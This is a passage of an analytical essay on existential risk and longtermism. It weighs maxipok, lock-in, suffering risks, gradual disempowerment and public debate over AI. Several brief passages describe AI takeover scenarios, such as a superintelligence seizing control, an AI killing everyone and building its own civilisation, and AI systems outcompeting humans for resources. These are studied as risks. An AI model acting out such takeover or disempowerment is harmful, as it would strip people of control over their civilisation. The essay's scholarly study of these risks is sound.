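For reasons of space, Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most for advanced AI, which is that a successful superintelligence might itself end the period of danger. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog relies on this argument in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* and adds that nobody has to be confident of it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that humanity could ever become almost perfectly safe, and a 10 percent chance that, if we avert one catastrophe, nothing else kills us before then. The expected value of averting that catastrophe is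 then a hundredth of what it would be if both were certain, which is still astronomical.

He is right about how averages work. If someone assigns a 1 percent chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of one in a million per century, that possibility alone makes the 10 percent cut worth about 160v, compared with 0.1v in the simple model. Thorstad's objections show that the time of perils hypothesis is unproven, but to show that the expected value is small, he would have to show that the hypothesis is extremely improbable. Whether anyone should act on small probabilities of vast value is a separate dispute.

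The reply changes the argument, as a commenter on the post observes. The argument first assumed that technology is dangerous and that many people could live in the future. It now also assumes that some technology could remove nearly all other dangers. Someone who doubts that such a technology is possible has much less reason to accept the argument. The technology would also have to make humanity safe without creating a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

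### Other disputed sums

Thorstad (2023) makes three further charges in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He published a revised version of the paper in the journal *Ethics* the next year.

Bostrom argued in 2013 that if the Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, the future holds about 10¹⁶ lives, so removing a millionth of a percentage point of risk saves 100 million lives in expectation. Thorstad objects that the reduction must apply to the total risk over the billion years, not just the risk this century. For humanity to have a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, a constant risk would have to be below about two in a million per century. The reduction could therefore require an enormous change in risk in every century, and we can't control what happens in most of them. The objection is good if risk is constant, but if nearly all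 the danger lies in this century, a small cut now reduces the total by about the same amount, and Bostrom's estimate is roughly right.

Another objection is that calculations for one danger ignore all the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1 percent, assuming that humanity would otherwise keep a population of ten billion for a million years. With their most favourable inputs, saving a year of life costs about 13 cents. If humanity faces a total risk of 20 percent a century, the cost rises to $50, because something else will probably destroy most of the future that the money protects. If the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is $250, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health charities. Many governments willingly spend tens of thousands of dollars to save a year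 of life, so the corrected cost would still be a bargain for them, although it often would not be with less favourable estimates of biological risk.

Thorstad's last criticism is that the large totals are based on how many people a planet or galaxy could support, rather than how many are likely to live there. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most developed countries. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. In that case, the number of lives lost to extinction would be several times the number of people now alive, but not millions of times.

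Thorstad acknowledges that a projection over many centuries is very uncertain, and new technologies or customs could reverse the decline. He also points out that digital populations might expand much more readily than human ones. But he finds that demography matters even if humanity settles the stars. In a model by Christian Tarsney, settlers expand at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending on survival is better than spending on global health if extinction risk is below about 1.3 percent a century. When Thorstad gives each colony a thousand years to fill up before it sends out new settlers, the threshold drops to about 0.15 percent.

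These corrections make a large difference if one starts with billions of future lives, but very little if one starts with 10⁵². The argument from astronomical stakes therefore depends heavily on how seriously one takes the most extravagant futures, as well as on whether the unborn count.

### What the living should pay for anyway

A government can justify a great deal of prevention without settling whether the loss of future generations counts. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

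Their estimates of the danger come mainly from Ord: over the next century, 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

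Shulman and Thornley propose a programme that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They discount this by 7 percent a year for ten years, as if all the benefits came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans who are already alive.

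These inputs are deliberately cautious. According to the paper, a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which makes the benefits more than five times the costs. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

The estimated reduction in risk is the weakest number. The paper defends it by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that match our evidence about our own, and claims that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what the estimate means but gives little evidence for it. If the true reduction were 0.05 percentage points, the programme would fail the paper's most cautious test, though it would still pass with the higher value of life and the lower discount rate. The case for preparing against pandemics is firmer because it doesn't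 depend on an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year.

Shulman and Thornley also think the argument from astronomical stakes would justify policies too extreme for a democracy. A government that accepted it might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Such a government would soon lose its voters' support. They argue that basing policy on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, so people who care about the far future should campaign for it.

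This argument gives strong support to spending more on safety, but weaker support to long delays. Very cautious regulation could deprive living people of cures for disease, and a cost-benefit analysis has to include that loss. The argument also gives little support to refuges designed to help distant generations rebuild after a collapse. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund those only if people now alive are willing to pay for them.

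## Whether the future is either nearly worthless or nearly ideal

The argument from astronomical stakes compares a vast future with none. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is based on the same two possibilities. It doesn't distinguish between a merely tolerable future and the best possible one, as long as humanity avoids an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when nearly all the likely futures are either very good or very bad, with a clear gap between them. It is less useful when many scenarios are about equally plausible and vary continuously in how good they are. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that the second description fits our situation better. They agree with Bostrom that the distant future matters enormously and disagree only about how to improve it.

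### Saving the future and improving it

MacAskill and Assadi call Bostrom's condition *dichotomy* and define it strictly. It holds if the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or very high, and if nothing we do can move that difference outside those two ranges.

They then split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The letter b stands for a baseline action, such as wasting the money one has to spend, and x for the action under consideration. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the gain from x is:

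(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first part is the *existential impact*, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is the *trajectory impact*, the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Maxipok is based only on the existential impact.

An invented case shows how following Maxipok can lead to the worse choice. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Without one, humanity has a 1 percent chance of extinction from bioterrorism this century. With one, the chance is zero, but the new government permanently reduces cultural and moral diversity and tightens its control over citizens, which makes the future 5 percent less valuable at all later times. If the freer future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it. Forming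 the government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05. Under Maxipok, governments should form it, although it is the worse choice. It would be the better choice if the risk of extinction without it were above 5 percent.

A defender of maxipok could reply that a future at 95 percent of full value is still in the high cluster, so the case is compatible with dichotomy. That seems right, but maxipok is then safe to follow only if the high cluster is extremely narrow. To derive maxipok from dichotomy, MacAskill and Assadi also assume that we can change the probability of catastrophe by a meaningful amount and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between clusters. They consider both assumptions fairly innocuous. But if the most anyone can do is lower the risk by one percentage point, differences within the high cluster would have to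 be well under 1 percent, so a difference of 5 percent is too large.

### Would surviving societies converge on the good?

One reason to believe in dichotomy is Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1 percent of the possible value would keep noticing and correcting its moral mistakes, and so go on to achieve 90 percent.

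*Beyond Maxipok*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a fuller argument for something similar. A great future requires people to get many decisions right, and they are vanishingly unlikely to do that by luck. If we reach one, it will almost certainly be through a process that makes good decisions systematically, and such a process would probably get nearly everything right. This explains why there might be few futures in the middle, but it doesn't show that a society which avoids extinction will have a good process. The post warns that the world could instead end up under a thoughtful dictatorship that misses what is valuable, and that this could be just as stable. It therefore adds a second target to maxipok, making it more likely that the world comes under "good reflective governance". Since nobody yet knows what that requires, it advises against committing to a particular version.

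MacAskill and Assadi consider an immortal dictator who controls the world. He might learn what is morally valuable and not care. If learning it would change his motives, he might arrange never to hear the arguments so that he keeps his current preferences. He also has no competitors, so competition between societies would not push him towards any particular way of life.

Economics suggests a subtler argument for convergence. Perhaps people get tired of spending on themselves much sooner than they get tired of doing good. Their preferences would then have the form:

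U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral goods. The benefit from x, f(x), levels off, while the benefit from y, g(y), rises in a nearly straight line. Suppose f(x) = log x and g(y) = 0.001y, with spending measured in today's annual incomes. An extra unit spent on oneself adds 1/x, while an extra unit spent on moral goods adds 0.001. This person cares very little about morality, and spends the first 1,000 incomes entirely on himself, but everything beyond that goes to moral goods. If he had a billion incomes, that would be 99.9999 percent of them. In a rich enough future, almost everyone with even a slight wish to do good would spend most of their wealth on moral goods.

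Selfish desires can also rise linearly with resources. Someone may want to live as long or collect as many galaxies as possible. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive is satisfied once they are, but if many people want this, their combined demand for wealth has no limit. People can also be sincerely wrong about what is good, and MacAskill and Assadi imagine them spending the wealth of the cosmos on endless temples to a favoured god.

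A commenter on a summary of the paper *Against Maxipok*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, defended a limited form of convergence. The commenter argued that people who want to do whatever is right, whatever that turns out to be, have a reason to share their evidence and may come to agree. But no amount of evidence will bring together people who simply want to help cows and people who simply want to help chickens. This seems a fair account of when convergence would happen, but it makes convergence depend on how many powerful people want to do whatever is right, and even those people could all agree on a mistaken view.

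### Is there a ceiling on how good the future can be?

If there is a low enough limit on how valuable a future can be, almost any decent future might come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi illustrate this with a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or elsewhere, all wonderfully happy and free. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Few of us would exchange this future for a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of a better future, however much better. So the common-sense utopia appears to have a large fraction of the value a future could have.

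Formally, one can add up everyone's well-being and pass the total through a function that always rises but never exceeds some maximum. Jones's utility function with a γ of 2 did the same for one person's consumption. To support maxipok, the maximum has to fall within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it, but high enough that we haven't nearly reached it already, since otherwise the future could add little value.

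A ceiling on value also makes the value of what we do depend on how well things are going elsewhere. It seems absurd that our choices today should depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, or on whether there are happy aliens. MacAskill and Assadi add that if the universe already contains a lot of well-being, people who believe in a ceiling may have to act almost as if there were none, because our actions would change the total only slightly, and value rises in a nearly straight line over such a small range.

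For example, suppose value is W/(W + 1), where W is total well-being. In an otherwise empty universe, a civilisation with a W of 10 achieves 91 percent of the maximum, and one with a W of 20 achieves 95 percent. If aliens already supply a million units of well-being, the larger civilisation adds almost exactly twice as much value as the smaller, and the clustering disappears. But the argument from aliens works against only some bounded functions. The hyperbolic tangent, which the paper gives as an example, flattens so fast that even with the aliens, the larger civilisation would add hardly more than the smaller one.

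### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The third defence of dichotomy is that one way of using matter and energy may produce vastly more value than any other. This defence assumes neither convergence nor a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical best product "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium is whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that filled space with valorium would have an enormously good future, and any other would achieve almost nothing by comparison.

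They make the claim precise with a threshold of a thousand. For it to hold, uses of resources that do some good but are not near-best must produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit as the near-best uses. The comparison covers only the uses that future people are likely to choose. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but this does not establish the claim, because people can deliberately produce rare arrangements, as they do when they build cars.

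The evidence is limited and comes mostly from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments before his epileptic fits. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which is still far short of a thousand times. However, perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there is some indication that pleasant feelings do too. This would make extreme peaks rare, although the pattern might hold only within one kind of experience. For example, holding a newborn baby could be far better than eating ice cream even if holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one.

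Intuitions about gambles are a further test. Most people would probably choose ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives over three days of the best experience possible followed by about ten years of feeling nothing good or bad on balance. If so, they don't regard the best possible experience as over a thousand times better than the best they have known. But we may be unable to imagine such an experience. Humans didn't evolve to be happy, and other minds might reach peaks of joy as extreme as our worst pain. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic, and this evidence hardly supports a stronger conclusion.

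### Divided futures

Even if valorium exists, different groups may end up owning different parts of the universe. Suppose people who want to produce it control 30 percent of the resources, and everyone else produces a thousandth as much value per unit of resources. The future is then worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 30 percent of the best possible. With other shares, it could be worth 5 percent or 80 percent. One person can also divide a fortune between valorium and private pleasures. The same argument works against convergence if some groups never converge. It is weaker against a ceiling, because a modest share of the universe might be enough to get near the maximum, unless the other groups use theirs to produce things of negative value.

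A commenter on the forum replied that dividing space among a vast number of groups could support dichotomy. The good and bad groups may average out to much the same total in every future, and the only thing left to influence would be whether humanity survives until the split. This argument works if the groups' values are like independent draws from a fixed distribution. But if one moral outlook has twice as many followers when settlement begins, its share of the universe may be twice as large, and averaging over more groups doesn't remove that difference. *Beyond Maxipok* makes the separate point that groups with different aims can trade. Trade would make divided futures with middling value less likely, though the post sets the question aside.

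### Uncertainty about dichotomy

We don't know whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling, or how much better the best uses of resources are than others. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty counts against the view that the future will be either nearly worthless or nearly ideal. If some theories predict that outcomes cluster at these extremes and others predict a smooth spread, the average of the predictions has plenty of probability in the middle.

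The paper argues that if theories with two clusters should dominate the average because they involve much higher stakes, the reasoning has no natural stopping point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 10 percent chance to the best uses being 1,000 times better than the others, a 1 percent chance to 100,000 times, and a 0.1 percent chance to ten billion times. Multiplying each chance by its ratio gives 100, then 1,000, then ten million. The most extreme theory counts for most, and a still more extreme one would count for more.

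The argument shows that certainty about dichotomy is unjustified, but maxipok can still give the right answer when there is considerable doubt. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that future people would eventually undo the damage done by the world government and lose nothing by it. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 5 percent, or 0.5 percent, which is less than the one-point fall in extinction risk. The government is then the better choice, and would be as long as the chance of undoing the damage was above 80 percent. Someone who thinks dichotomy is probable but unproven could therefore follow maxipok in many cases and still be acting on expected value.

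### Lock-in

Another defence of maxipok is that perhaps only existential catastrophes affect the distant future, and the effects of everything else, including wars and dictatorships, eventually fade. This defence doesn't assume that possible futures cluster near worthless or near ideal.

However, if even the effects of dictatorships fade over time, this supports maximising the chance that a civilisation originating with humans survives, which is a narrower rule than maxipok. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would satisfy that rule. Anyone who counts a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe already accepts that some things other than extinction can last.

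*Lock-in* is the point at which values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. MacAskill and Assadi think it is at least as likely as extinction this century, and they describe two ways it could happen. First, a government could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, to enforce a constitution. Human officials die and are replaced by people with other ideas, but an AGI could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and reload the original to check that its goals hadn't drifted. Second, stars are so far apart that whoever holds a star system may be able to defend it against a much richer attacker, so the first division of territory in space could last indefinitely.

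Temporary power can become permanent. A dictator who is secure for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then acquire AGI within those twenty. This is a reason to care about events well before any final lock-in, such as whether today's most powerful countries stay democratic.

The forum discussion included some doubts that a regime could be made permanent. An AI that keeps learning might come to understand its own goals differently, even if nobody rewrites them, and chance behaviour could open a way out of a regime that was meant to last for ever. Small chances of escape add up over millions of years. But the argument against maxipok doesn't require a regime to be literally permanent. A regime that lasted for a tenth of humanity's future and halved its value in that time would reduce the future's total value by 5 percent, as much as the world government does.

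MacAskill and Assadi recommend delaying lock-in and improving whatever does get locked in. Countries could make treaties on space or the rights of digital minds expire unless renewed, and could temporarily ban claims to territory beyond Earth. They could also prevent any one company or state from controlling AGI. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that people concerned with the long-term future work on any event where decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1 percent, whether or not the event threatens an existential catastrophe.

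### How much room there is for improvement

MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, that avoiding catastrophe does not offer by far the largest gains. If it did, a rule that ignores small improvements might still be good advice. He measures the future against the "best feasible" one, meaning a future that goes better than 99.99 percent of the possibilities. In his example, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century without an existential catastrophe, and a future in which it survives is worth 10 percent of the best feasible one. He says his own views are close to these figures.

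Removing all the risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 10, or 2 percentage points of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future ideal would add 0.8 × 90, or 72 points, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of survival from 10 percent to 12.5 percent would add as much as removing all the risk.

These results depend almost entirely on the 10 percent figure. If surviving futures were instead worth 90 percent of the best, removing the risk would add 18 points and perfecting those futures would add 8. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the low figure by arguing that "eutopia", a future with at least 90 percent of the best feasible value, is a small target. Even the common-sense utopia might improve on the present only slightly compared with what would still be possible. Someone who thinks value has a ceiling will reject this argument, so the case for the low figure depends partly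 on the dispute over how value adds up.

A large gap also gives no reason to act if nobody knows how to close it. MacAskill considers this the best argument against his position, and claims only that improving futures in which humanity survives deserves roughly as much priority as ensuring survival. In *How to make the future better*, the last essay of the main series, he warns that many of his proposals may be misguided or even harmful, and some may conflict with reducing existential risk.

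### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had earlier worked with Ord on defining existential catastrophe, replied to MacAskill and Assadi on the Effective Altruism Forum (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He first objected to the phrase "if Maxipok is false", because Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can't be true or false. It should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules that people might realistically follow. The world-government case shows that maxipok can fail, as all such rules can, but not that it fails often.

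Cotton-Barratt also thinks the strict definition of dichotomy is too easy a target, and doubts that Bostrom would have accepted it. He proposes a weaker version, which covers only things that could be locked in, would have predictable long-term effects, and would move us away from the best outcomes. Most of these, he suggests, would make the future less than 10 percent as good as it would have been without the lock-in. They would therefore be existential catastrophes themselves, and anyone following maxipok would already try to prevent them. He stresses the word "most", and accepts that a universe split evenly between a good civilisation and a worthless one would be an exception.

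Cotton-Barratt's version is considerably more plausible than the original, and it narrows the practical disagreement. A permanent dictatorship, or a decision to give digital minds no rights, might well destroy over 90 percent of the future's value, in which case both sides would try to stop it. They still disagree about milder cases, such as a world government that reduces that value by 5 percent or a division of space that reduces it by 40 percent. Whether most lock-ins are mild or ruinous is an empirical question, and neither side has much evidence about it. Cotton-Barratt reports an intuition, and the 5 percent is an assumption for the sake of example.

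He wanted the critics to offer practical guidance for finding better things to do, and to argue that following it would work better than following maxipok. The paper lists some things to do, but it mainly argues that good alternatives exist. Another commenter pointed out that maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they are far less likely to agree on which values should govern it afterwards. A country that announced it was improving the world's permanent values would alarm its rivals, and the resulting race might increase the risk of catastrophe.

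A reader of the summary objected that people often don't know how to reduce existential risk. Some want to slow AI development, while others want to continue and solve the safety problems before a less careful developer gets there. Both groups already want to avoid catastrophe, but they can't use that shared aim to decide which approach is right. This limits how much guidance maxipok gives, though people following a rule about improving lock-in would know even less about how to do so.

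### Futures worse than extinction

A future could be worse than extinction, which the two-outcome picture treats as the worst case. MacAskill and Assadi describe an "infernotopia", in which someone has used all the solar system's resources to sustain a huge number of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain. Making such a world ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse, though making a happy world ten times larger may not make it ten times better. So there is probably no limit to how bad a future could be, even if there is a limit to how good it could be.

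The formula for the value of an action counted every catastrophe as zero, so it fails if some catastrophes are worse than extinction. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of a good future worth 100, a 9 percent chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 1 percent chance of a hellish future worth −1,000. The expected value is 90 − 10 = 80. A harsh system of global control then lowers the chance of extinction to 4 percent but raises the chance of the hellish future to 2 percent. The total risk of catastrophe has fallen from 10 percent to 6 percent, so the change is an improvement under maxipok. Yet the expected value has fallen to 94 − 20 = 74. Under maxipok, replacing extinction with a hellish future makes no difference, because both count as existential catastrophes. Making a terrible future less terrible also counts for nothing when nobody can prevent it.

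If goodness has a ceiling but badness has no floor, a tiny chance of vast suffering can make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If one common-sense utopia is close to the most good there can be, while misery adds up across stars, a chance of more than one in 10²² that someone fills them all with suffering would be enough. On such a view it might be best to promote extinction, the opposite of what maxipok recommends. MacAskill and Assadi raise this as a problem for anyone who defends maxipok with a ceiling on goodness. The result depends on a minute probability of an immense harm, so any doubt about whether such probabilities should guide action applies here too.

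One commenter thought vast numbers of lives not worth living were very unlikely, since people who would rather die could end their lives. He made an exception for suffering that someone deliberately creates as a threat against those who care about it. But his argument covers only beings who understand their situation and are free to end their lives, which excludes farm animals and might exclude a digital mind whose owner controls the off switch.

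MacAskill accepts that *s-risks*, which are risks of astronomical amounts of suffering, might be the top priority on some values. In unpublished work, he estimates that suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. But he expects people to create great evils less often than they miss chances to create great goods, and he notes that many people who work on s-risks have concluded that they are "clueless" about how to reduce these risks. For these reasons, he suspects that improving good futures usually deserves higher priority than preventing hellish ones, though he is far from certain.

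## Extinction and utopia in public argument

In politics, people mostly bring up extinction and utopia to argue for a policy, and opposing camps use the same two outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares cite extinction to justify the global ban they want. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), argued that AI could prevent deaths from disease and accidents, and he called the deaths caused by slowing it down "a form of murder". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, cites both outcomes. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggested AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten, and said most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks.

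Andreessen and Yudkowsky and Soares could both be right, he that delay would lead to deaths and they that haste might kill everyone. Whether delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it would make the technology, and readers can't learn that from a vivid account of extinction or of cured disease.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Most talk of extinction brings to mind a single disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this *decisive* risk: the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. She contrasts it with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, no single one of which matters much.

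Her example is set in 2040. Fake material has made reasonable public debate almost impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens, the citizens resist, and the governments respond with more surveillance. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to fix.

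Small risks can add up even without such interactions. If each of 50 new uses of AI carried a 0.5 percent chance of irreversible disaster, none would look alarming, but the total risk would be 22 percent. Kasirzadeh makes the stronger claim that earlier harms make later ones more dangerous.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any disaster. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because states and firms need human workers. About 60 percent of American GDP pays for labour. If AI does the work instead, most people lose their main source of income and their ability to strike. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a say. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't, and the winners can spend their wealth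 on influencing laws and public opinion.

In the milder outcome, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can't meet their basic needs even though the world's measured wealth is high.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that both accounts describe feedback that worsens the harm but none that corrects it, as if people would not organise against their own decline. There is plenty of historical evidence that people do resist. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect it to weaken as states and firms stop needing people. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, since a general strike, for example, is a serious threat only while humans run the power stations. Jedlička also expects major social conflict, possibly before the most advanced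 systems arrive.

A permanent loss of human control is an existential catastrophe however slowly it happens, and Kulveit and colleagues classify it that way. A defender of the two-outcome picture can therefore count gradual disempowerment as a catastrophe. But the surgery comparison and the break-even calculations assume that somebody decides whether to launch. Gradual disempowerment happens through thousands of decisions that each look sensible to the firm or ministry making them, with no launch to decide on. The milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but no longer direct most of their civilisation's resources, is also hard to classify. They have lost an enormous amount if those resources could have done great good, but much less if a comfortable life is close to the best there is.

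### The promise of utopia

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object mainly to the promise of utopia. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the goal of building AGI to a group of overlapping movements with historical links to eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026). Gebru and Torres argue that the hope of paradise has turned AGI into a goal its builders rarely question, even though nobody can properly test the safety of a machine with no defined purpose.

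In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) raise the related worry that people could use a grand enough goal to justify sacrificing the rights of people alive today. Maximizing expected value can justify this if the promised benefit is large enough, as some of Jones's results for infinite consumption show. Jecker and colleagues also point out that leaders of AI companies have a conflict of interest when they lead the public debate about ethics.

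However, the origins of an idea don't show whether it is true. The movements on the list also don't all favour building AGI. Yudkowsky, a leading figure in one of them, wants to ban superintelligence. Concern about extinction doesn't require a belief in utopia either. Shulman and Thornley's case for preventing catastrophes relies mostly on the ordinary value of living people's lives. The criticism is strongest against people who cite paradise as a reason to accept danger. They need to show that the technology would deliver it and that a safer route would not.

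Grand expectations can also help cause the danger they describe. Jedlička gives the standard example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, a government that believes the first country to build superintelligence will win everything has a reason to race, and the race makes an accident more likely.

### A few people's judgement

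In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that research on existential risk depends on a moral outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", that doesn't represent most of humanity. They say its followers confuse what could destroy humanity with what an ideal future would be, and they want researchers to separate the two questions. They also want the field to become more diverse and its policy recommendations more democratic.

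When people discuss only extinction and utopia, they argue mostly about the probability of each, which few claim to be able to estimate. Ordinary political questions, such as who owns the machines, can then seem minor. Bareis and colleagues found some evidence of this in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, few of which discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. But their review left out books, blogs and other work without peer review, which they say dominate the debate, so they may have missed some of the better arguments.

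A small, unrepresentative group can still be right about a danger. Extinction would kill people of every nationality and moral outlook, and almost everyone wants to avoid it. People agree far less about utopia, so a narrow group's values are most likely to mislead it on that subject. Cremer and Kemp's proposal to separate the two questions addresses this problem without requiring anyone to stop studying extinction.

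### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Jecker and colleagues also claim that headlines about extinction divert attention from immediate problems such as unfair treatment by AI systems. *Nature*'s editors made a similar complaint in 2023. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) publicly registered their hypotheses and then tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

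In three experiments, researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were, or how much those outcomes would matter. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

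Headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't reduce people's belief that AI could cause immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

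One result suggests that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Participants in the third experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

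These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about present harms. They are weaker evidence about governments and funders, because a participant can rate every problem highly, but a parliament has limited time and a research fund has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same point. Five headlines on one afternoon may also have a different effect from years of news coverage. The claim could still be true of institutions, but its supporters would need evidence about laws and budgets.

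### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that utopian and dystopian pictures both misdescribe AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will spread over decades, not that it is unimportant.

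"AI as Normal Technology" mainly argues that better AI methods don't change the economy until companies turn them into products and organisations learn to use them. Factory owners had electric power for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because they first had to redesign their factories around production lines. AI spreads even more slowly where errors can hurt people. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

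Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and a machine that took its orders disastrously literally would fail those early tests. They recommend *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and recover from shocks, over *nonproliferation*, keeping powerful AI in a few hands. Resilience includes checking hospitals and power grids for security flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They acknowledge that the two approaches can conflict. Releasing powerful models openly helps defenders and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology, but it could let an uncontrollable superintelligence loose.

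AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects very fast progress, argues that the pace of change depends on the boldest users. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but the reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The boldest users are the AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research immediately. If AI can largely take over that research, its abilities could grow enormously before most of the economy has adapted. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect the automation of research to increase gradually.

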